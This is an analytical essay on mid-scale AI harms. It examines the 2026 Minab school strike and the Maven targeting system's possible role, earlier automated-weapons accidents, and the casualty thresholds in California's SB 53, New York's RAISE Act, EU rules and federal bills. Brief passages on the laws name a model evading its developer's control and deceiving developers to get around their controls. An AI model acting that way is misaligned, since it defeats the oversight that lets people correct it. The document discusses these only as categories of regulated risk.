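Research funding might show priorities better than paper counts, because funders have to choose between projects. This would require comparing money for making military AI safer with money for reducing other AI risks, and total military research budgets are too broad for that. Current Affairs puts the US Department of Defense's spending on basic research at more than $3 billion in 2022, but that covers all subjects. The essay also mentions an AI project at Carnegie Mellon University, worth over $3 million, on reconnaissance tools to increase soldiers' "lethality and survivability". Such a project could include work on preventing errors, but its budget can't be counted as safety spending just because it involves military AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their analysis and list its influence on the two fields as an open question.

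If military accidents get too little attention, the split between AI safety and AI ethics may not be the reason. The essay in Current Affairs blames military funding, which could discourage researchers from describing weapons as a harm, and Silicon Valley's reluctance to challenge the US government. Secrecy could also play a part, since outsiders can't easily study a system whose design and errors are classified. All three would remain even if the two fields merged.

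A split between the fields should lead to neglect of every kind of mid-scale harm, yet AI safety researchers work on cyberattacks and biological weapons. One possible explanation is that they study mid-scale harms when they can imagine them growing much larger. An engineered germ that kills a million people might have killed billions with a few changes, but no such changes would make a missile that hits the wrong building end humanity. If that explanation is right, the most neglected harms would be those that kill many people but have no obvious path to extinction, such as targeting errors and faulty medical software.

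## What does the record of military AI accidents show?

The best-documented candidate for a mid-scale AI accident is still the Minab school strike of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. There is good evidence about why the US military mistook the school for a military target, but it is harder to tell whether AI made the mistake more likely, partly because the Pentagon had still not published its investigation by late October.

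### The Minab school strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. They also show public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

On the morning of the strike, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. AP (2026), which reconstructed the attack from video, satellite images and interviews, reported that at least one father had already taken his son away when the missiles hit. Five parents died, and each had at least one child who was also killed.

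Counts of the dead run from 156 to 182. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and gives a range of 157 to 168. The UN fact-finding mission also counted 157, and Amnesty International counted 156. Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died. The highest count, 182, comes from CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), which says Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. AP gives 168 as the state media's total, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Even the lowest count is three times the minimum for a mid-scale catastrophe.

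American planners chose the building because the military's records still described it as part of the base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report on how this happened. The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on staff entering data by hand. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to MIDB, and the note never reached the commanders. MIDB's replacement is years behind schedule, and GAO pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

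The military had other chances to catch the error:

- Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.
- The software for developing targets displayed alerts that old intelligence needed checking again. Officials ignored them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
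- The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who began working on civilian harm there in 2024, told AP that the list was known to be out of date, and that staff cuts later stopped his office's work on updating it.
- Reviewers normally look at targets again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did.

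The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found that the United States had deliberately aimed at the building without adequately checking what it was, and called this more than negligence. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the US acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". AsiaOne also reports that the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, which most other accounts do not mention.

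A strike counts as an accident here if the harm was unintended, even if the strike was reckless. The planners meant to destroy the building, but there is no evidence that they knew it was a school.

The American investigation has moved slowly. CNN's sources said that within a week of the strike, an initial damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible. Investigators submitted their findings in April to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, but by early July nobody had ordered the usual deeper review of the intelligence. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. By contrast, after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its operations within a month.

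In July, members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to release the findings of its investigation into a strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Bloomberg's sources said Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections, according to EconoTimes.

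### Did AI contribute?

The Maven Smart System is a military AI system made by the software company Palantir. It began as Project Maven in 2017, when the Pentagon wanted software to sort through drone footage. By 2026 it combined satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can use it to list targets by type, rank them, match them with weapons and draw up new lists after each attack. Since late 2024 it has also included Anthropic's language model Claude. Maven is a decision-support system, so officers are supposed to approve each target before a strike.

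The Decoder reports that Maven with Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The White House said in April that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day.

In March, most officials blamed people for the Minab strike. Investigators had considered whether AI or other data-processing software was at fault, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Washington Post (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that analysts had built up over decades, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

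Later reports described a larger role for Maven. Klare wrote in May that the school had been added to "an AI-generated target list" without adequate supervision, but also that AI's role was unclear. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, Maven used the outdated record and recommended the site for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

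David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the decision. Bloomberg's account is consistent with this. It describes software that informed officers but didn't order or carry out the attack.

The March and September accounts are mostly compatible. An outdated record could have been the original error, and Maven could have passed it on to officers who trusted it too much. How much difference Maven made depends on whether a slower process would have found the school. It might not have, since people who presumably had more time had already missed it in several reviews. But officers assembling the list by hand might have struck fewer sites on the first day and left a low-priority one for later.

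Nearly all the sources are anonymous, and many may have an interest in blaming either the software or the staff. On the present evidence, the outdated record was the main cause, and overreliance on Maven plausibly contributed. Minab was therefore probably a military AI accident, though this is disputed.

### Earlier accidents

Automated weapons caused deaths long before language models existed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and both of the jet's crew members died. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that the military had trained operators to trust the software.

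Unlike the Patriot crews, who needed to question their computers' data, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* might have avoided a disaster by relying on theirs more. On July 3, 1988, they shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, believed it was a warplane descending toward them.

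During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, according to *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars and The Intercept. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle, which was carrying three men whom Shabibi describes as farm laborers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of civilian harm. If Shabibi's account is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but people misjudged it as a threat.

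Only two of these cases, Iran Air 655 and Minab, killed more than 50 people, and AI was not clearly the main cause of either. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such accidents happen. There could also be others that nobody outside the military knows about, because the US government keeps secret which strikes used Maven.

### Speed, coupling and trust

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered an influential explanation of such disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He studied nuclear plants, chemical works and other systems that are interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unexpected ways. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly or automatically that there is little chance to stop an error. Perrow argued that some serious accidents are to be expected in such systems even if each part is well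 made and the staff are competent.

Patriot fits this description well. Its radar, identification equipment and software interacted in ways its operators did not understand, and they had very little time to decide whether to fire.

Minab fits it only partly. The databases were coupled too loosely, so a correct note sat unread for seven years. The tight coupling came at the end, when the military had a long list of targets and wanted to strike many of them on the first day. Connecting the databases would help with the first problem, but it could create a new one, because an error in one database would reach all the others faster.

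Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). Maas argues that even narrow AI systems are prone to these accidents because they are often opaque, connected to other systems and used in competitive settings. Their failures can spread quickly and be hard to detect in time. War is especially competitive, since a commander who pauses to check may give the enemy time to move or attack.

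In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, emphasized a different danger, which is that copies of the same software can repeat a mistake everywhere they run. A person usually makes a mistake only once or a few times before someone notices. With software, the damage depends partly on how long people take to intervene. If a program recommends 300 targets a day, a flaw makes 1% of them wrong, and officers approve everything, there will be 30 mistaken strikes if it takes ten days to find the flaw. Scharre was mainly concerned with weapons that choose and attack targets themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to a decision-support system whose users approve every recommendation.

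Users may well accept a computer's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approving targets could become "a mere formality". A human approval step helps only if the person has the time, information and authority to say no. At Minab, the biggest problem was the information. An officer who checked Maven's recommendation against the target database would have found that they agreed, because Maven was using the same outdated record.

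### Could AI reduce civilian deaths?

People make the same mistakes without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

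Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the Minab error, in which people overlooked changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school. According to Reuters, the school even appeared in a list of Iranian businesses. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts therefore want software that automatically checks each target against services such as Google Maps and sends anything suspicious to a person. Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

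This is a convincing argument that AI could have prevented the strike, but it isn't evidence that AI has reduced civilian deaths overall. Software had already flagged old intelligence as a problem, and officials reportedly ignored the warnings. Another automatic warning would have helped only if someone had to resolve it before the strike could go ahead.

Shabibi tried to test the claim in Somalia, where US forces began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The investigation found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived and found no evidence that AI targeting had reduced it.

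But either of two other changes could have raised civilian deaths without any contribution from AI. In March 2017 the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and strikes became more frequent over the following years. Since nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, researchers can't compare strikes with and without it under the same rules. The study is a good reason to doubt that Maven brought a large and obvious improvement, but it can't show that Maven made things worse.

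Even a real improvement in accuracy might not reduce deaths, because AI also lets armed forces attack more targets:

expected mistaken strikes = number of strikes × chance that each is a mistake

Suppose a military without AI could attack 5,000 targets in a campaign and would make a mistake in 1 of every 500. It would expect 10 mistaken strikes. If AI halves the error rate to 1 in 1,000 but allows 13,000 strikes, the military should expect 13. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars that have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but also warns that military AI could make deadly errors at scale. The comparison is weaker than it looks because self-driving cars don't usually lead people to make two or three times as many journeys.

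The calculation leaves out some possible benefits of speed. If faster attacks end a war sooner, fewer civilians might die from hunger, disease or later fighting. There is no good estimate of this effect for Iran, and speed could also lead a government to start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

### Who has to prevent the next one?

The laws of war already require armed forces to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether or not they use AI. According to Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026), the UN mission found that the US had failed in this duty. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March, on the grounds that the military used outdated intelligence. However, the mission can only report its findings and cannot punish anyone. It asked to meet US officials but received no response.

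AI rules mostly exclude military systems. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, does not apply to systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A system like Maven could therefore recommend missile targets in Europe without meeting the Act's requirements, many of which apply to software that ranks job applicants.

The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons. But its definition of an autonomous weapon, like Baum's, leaves out decision-support systems, so these reviews would not normally cover Maven.

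International talks have also concentrated on weapons that can attack without human intervention, and a treaty limited to those would not cover decision-support systems. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and a group of experts had until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The talks are held under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a few reluctant states can block an agreement.

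A separate series of summits covers military AI more broadly, including decision support. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles on human responsibility, testing and training, but the United States and China did not. The principles are not binding, so even their endorsement would have been mainly a statement of intent.

AI companies can refuse certain work, but that has limited effect if others will do it. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. Klare reports that after Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon barred it from military work and recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

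This leaves much of the job to the military's own staff. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent and investigate civilian casualties, and placed specialists in its major commands. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked commanders whether to cut 65% of these staff but keep the program running, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the program. The Advocate reports that nine commanders chose the first option, which preserved the most. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Hegseth rejected their advice.

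The cuts went well over 65%. A workforce of 200 shrank by 90%, and Central Command's civilian-casualty team went from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by The Daily Beast. The Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that officials were in effect shutting down parts of the plan and might be breaking federal law, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The Intercept (2026) adds that the military had stopped funding a database of civilian harm. On the day the inspector general's report came out, the commander of the Iran war said the US could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

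A former Pentagon official told AP that the Minab strike was a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Bloomberg also linked the cuts to the lack of a prior assessment of the site by civilian-harm specialists. But the record had been wrong for about a decade, including the years when the program was growing, and the no-strike list was already out of date. More staff would have given the military a better chance of finding the school, but they might still have missed it, especially among thousands of targets.

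In August, the Pentagon was considering partially restoring the program, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman and Fadel, 2026). *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the US sent no delegation to an allied meeting on protecting civilians the following month, even though it had co-founded the effort.

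### A standard that calls one death catastrophic

The US military already has a severity scale for accidents. *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon standard from 2012, describes how engineers should find and reduce hazards in weapons, vehicles and other defense systems. Any one of the harms listed for a category is enough to put a hazard in it. The standard also has criteria for environmental damage, which the table leaves out.

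| Severity category | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in the hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
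| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work days | Under $100,000 |

The standard's "catastrophic" category starts at one death or $10 million in damage, compared with about 50 deaths or $1 billion for a mid-scale catastrophe. Engineers combine the severity category with a probability level, from "frequent" down to "improbable", to rate the risk. If a hazard remains, an official with enough authority must formally accept the risk before people are exposed to it.

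A low threshold makes sense for this purpose because it gives engineers a reason to examine anything that could kill someone. It is much less helpful for choosing between hazards, because it puts a faulty ejection seat that could kill one pilot in the same category as a targeting error that could kill 157 people. Chernobyl and Fukushima similarly share the top level of the nuclear scale.

In principle, the standard covers decision-support software. It sorts software into five categories by how much control the software has over a hazard. The "influential" category is for software that produces safety-related information for an operator who makes the decision, and Maven seems to fit it. When a hazard could kill someone, the standard calls for developers of influential software to analyze its requirements and architecture and to test it in depth for safety. If the software acts autonomously,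 they must also analyze its detailed design and code.

This lighter treatment assumes that the operator will catch some of the software's errors. If officers approve nearly every recommendation within seconds, Maven has more control in practice than its category suggests. A careful safety team would classify Maven by how officers use it, and perhaps plant wrong targets in an exercise to measure how often officers reject them.

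It is less clear whether the standard protects foreign civilians. It defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional death, injury or damage, whatever the victims' nationality. But its introduction emphasizes protecting personnel and defense property, and engineers usually apply it to failures such as a missile exploding in its launcher or flying off course. The missiles at Minab apparently worked as designed and went where officers had sent them.

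The Pentagon could close this gap without writing a new scale. The standard takes effect mainly through contracts, so a contract for targeting software could require developers to treat recommending a strike on a protected site as a hazard. A single likely civilian death would then put the hazard in the top category, and a named official would have to accept the remaining risk before the military used the software.

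## Where do AI laws and company policies set the line for catastrophe?

Under the Pentagon's accident standard, a single death is catastrophic. American laws on advanced AI set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. They also count only harm caused in one of a few ways, so an AI accident could kill hundreds of people and not legally be a catastrophe.

### The thresholds compared

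California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they too must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

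The European Union sets a much lower threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules, explains that a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act can be the death of one person. It can also be serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a violation of fundamental rights, a serious cybersecurity breach, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets out how quickly developers of general-purpose models should report each kind.

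AI companies also have policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's original policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used nearly the same figures to define "severe harm". The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set the line by what a model can do, such as greatly helping a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties.

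| Rule | Casualties | Money | Single incident required? | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Publish a plan; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Publish a plan; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
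| EU AI Act and code of practice | One death, or serious harm to one person | Serious harm to property, with no figure | No minimum scale | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | Have safeguards in place before releasing a model that could cause such harm |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Not specified | Strengthen security and safeguards as models become more capable |
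| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No figure | No figure | Not specified | Strengthen security and safeguards when a model reaches a set level of capability |

An accident that killed 500 people would be well above the American legal threshold but below the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. In California, large developers can't rely on those higher figures, because their published plans must cover catastrophic risks as the state defines them. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy several times. The main parts of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, include developers' risk reports and outside reviews of them.

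The EU rules also reach more models, because their strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above California's threshold and around fifteen more above the EU's. Both counts are probably too low, since companies rarely publish how much computing they use.

### More than 50 deaths can still fall outside the law

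In California and New York, the harm must come from a frontier model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Both laws also exclude information that people could easily get elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

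The Minab school strike killed more than three times as many people as the threshold requires, but it would almost certainly not qualify. Even if the version of Claude in the Maven targeting system was a frontier model, the missiles were conventional, officers were supposed to approve each target, and no model escaped anyone's control, so the exclusion for lawful government activity would not be needed.

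The laws probably wouldn't cover the 400 deaths in the hypothetical dosing case either. If doctors approve the doses, there is human oversight. If the software gives the drugs automatically, an unintended error still wouldn't normally be murder or assault, and the laws don't list negligent killing. So a court might never have to decide whether the deaths were one incident or 400.

Whether a cyberattack counts as a catastrophe can depend on how the definition treats human oversight. If a model breaks into a hospital network on its own and 60 patients die, the attack counts. It might not count if a criminal directed the model at every step, because the criminal arguably supplied the human oversight.

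These limits are defensible because the laws address dangers from the most capable models, and other laws already cover faulty medical products. But a developer can comply fully with SB 53 without considering most of the accidental deaths in the mid-scale band, and few other rules cover military accidents.

### Where 50 and $1 billion came from

The figures seem to have come from political negotiation. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, referred to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to CSIS. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 doubled the dollar figure. Its casualty figure was more than 100 people until the summer of 2025 and had fallen to 50 by September.

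No official explanation of either number seems to exist. The findings at the start of SB 53 don't justify them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, including dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, but the list does not explain the lower casualty figure. Legislators may have lowered it in return for some of these concessions, though there is no direct evidence for that.

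The drafters halved the casualty figure but left the $1 billion unchanged, so they do not seem to have derived one from the other.

Other legislators then adopted California's figures. New York changed its law to match, and CSIS reports that bills in Illinois and Massachusetts also lowered their thresholds from 100 to 50. CSIS says AI rules are similar in large part because the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups worked on many of them. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* guesses that the thresholds in a federal bill with the same numbers are "as low as they think they can get away with". This guess fits the history better than the idea that someone calculated the thresholds.

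California also has no procedure for revising its harm figures. Each year, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the harm figures. Unlike FEMA's damage threshold, the $1 billion figure isn't adjusted for inflation. With inflation of 3% a year, $1 billion in 2035 would be worth about $744 million in 2025 dollars, so the threshold will slowly get easier to reach.

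### What a single threshold encourages

Suppose a developer estimates that the worst plausible misuse of its model would seriously injure or kill 45 people. SB 53 does not require a plan for that risk, but it would if the estimate were 55. Nobody can forecast an attack that precisely, and the developer makes the estimate, so it can resolve doubts in its own favor. Food analysts did something similar when they placed areas just below the 20% line for a hunger crisis, although they had less to gain from it.

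The law also sets no minimum probability for the "foreseeable and material" risks it covers. A 1 in 10 chance of an attack with 40 casualties and a 1 in 1,000 chance of one with 4,000 both have an expected harm of four casualties. The first can never be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but the second is one if a court considers a 1 in 1,000 chance material.

This may matter less than it seems for biological weapons or a model that escapes control, because people who worry about these risks usually have far more than 50 deaths in mind. It probably matters more for cyberattacks, where the damage could easily be either $200 million or $2 billion.

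Developers also have some duties below the threshold. They must report any loss of control, or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), that leads to even one death or injury. They must also report when a model deceives them outside a test to get around their controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. But if a model carried out a cyberattack that killed 30 people, the developer would have to report it only if it also fitted one of these categories.

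The duties stay the same however far a risk exceeds the threshold. A developer that foresees 60 deaths and one that foresees six million must both publish a plan and summarize their assessments. SB 53's findings call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and the law allows but doesn't require developers to use "multiple-tiered thresholds" in their plans. Its fines depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million each, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the state legislature's bill text.

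The final version of SB 53 may also be weaker than an earlier one against harms that build up over time, even though it halved the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. The earlier version counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, but the final law kept only "a single incident". Suppose a model attacks 60 hospitals over three months without human direction, and two patients die at each. Under the earlier wording, the attacks would probably be one course of conduct with 120 deaths, which passes the old threshold. Under the final wording, a developer could argue that they were 60 incidents with two deaths each. Reinsurance contracts can lead to similar disputes over what counts as one incident.

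### How the EU deadlines differ

The EU code varies its deadlines with the kind of harm. CSIS gives them as follows:

| Harm | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines don't strictly follow severity. A developer has longer to report a death than a power cut, probably because officials may still be able to contain a failure spreading through a power grid. The deadline is the same for one death as for 5,000, unless the event also disrupts infrastructure.

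The low starting point is more useful for mid-scale harm than the graded deadlines. If the code covered the faulty dosing model, its developer would have to report the first death it learned of, without deciding whether that death belonged to a larger incident. After ten reports from ten hospitals, an official might notice the pattern. Under SB 53, the developer might have no duty to report any of the 400 deaths.

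The drawback is the number of doubtful reports. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular models, and some will die after following bad advice that may not have contributed to their deaths. An office that receives thousands of such reports could overlook the few that matter. The EU also depends on developers finding out about deaths, which is hard when a hospital uses a product that another company built on the developer's model.

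California and New York both exempt individual reports from their public records laws, so the public will learn less than people might expect from the reporting duties. Each state will publish an anonymized summary every year, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028.

### The threshold in Congress

California and New York use the threshold to decide what developers must disclose. Neither law lets officials block a model's release for being too dangerous. Under two federal proposals, officials would use the same figures to decide whether to block a release.

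On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As reported, this list is shorter than California's, which also includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

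The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Outside evaluators would check the developers' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently weren't a problem. The same criticism applies to the main alternative, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The bill sets its threshold at harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and its emergency powers also require the risk to be imminent.

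The main differences are in who decides and how fast. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day.

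The FRONTIER Act would also close some of the gaps in the state laws. It adds cyber weapons to the list, which would probably cover the criminal who directs a model's attack on a hospital. Developers would have to report any loss of control or theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt. Precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. A risk to six million people would therefore require stronger precautions than a risk to 60, at least for the very large developers that must hire a licensed evaluator. The bill's tiers sort developers by revenue and spending on AI, not by how much harm their models could do.

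### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Many safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. The Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules as AI improved.

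Blocking a model would also be difficult. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get under the draft than it is now.

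The critics have a strong point about speed. The department can ask for an order only once a risk is imminent, and by then it may have little time to prepare and win a case. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards.

The best argument for going to court first is that officials could abuse a power to suspend models. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. When it published the policy framework behind the draft in June, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Hashim thinks the company put its own protection first, but still says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

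An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Stanciuc reported on October 20 that the company had told lawmakers about the planned rewrite.

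The FRONTIER Act was before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much stricter law that would ban superintelligent AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who ignore the ban, TechSpot reports. If either the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft passed in its current form, federal rules would override much of California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, but the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion would stay.

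## How well do existing graded scales of AI harm work?

American laws set a single threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Researchers and international bodies have developed scales with several grades, which could distinguish 60 deaths from six million. Most of these scales were designed to sort incident reports or assess a particular AI model, so they may not help people decide which harms deserve the most effort.

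### What the scales are for

*Adding structure to AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a framework for people who classify AI incidents. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly or which has no physical effect. Its categories include bias and violations of privacy, and users can add their own. The framework sorts harms by kind, not by size, but an earlier CSET taxonomy graded overall severity. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 46 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, six as severe and 16 as unclear.

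Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, built a severity scale on CSET's categories. A language model summarizes the reports of an incident and lists the harms. It then grades each harm in a separate step, without seeing the commentary in the original reports, because that commentary had led to mistakes. In the current version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, there are 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

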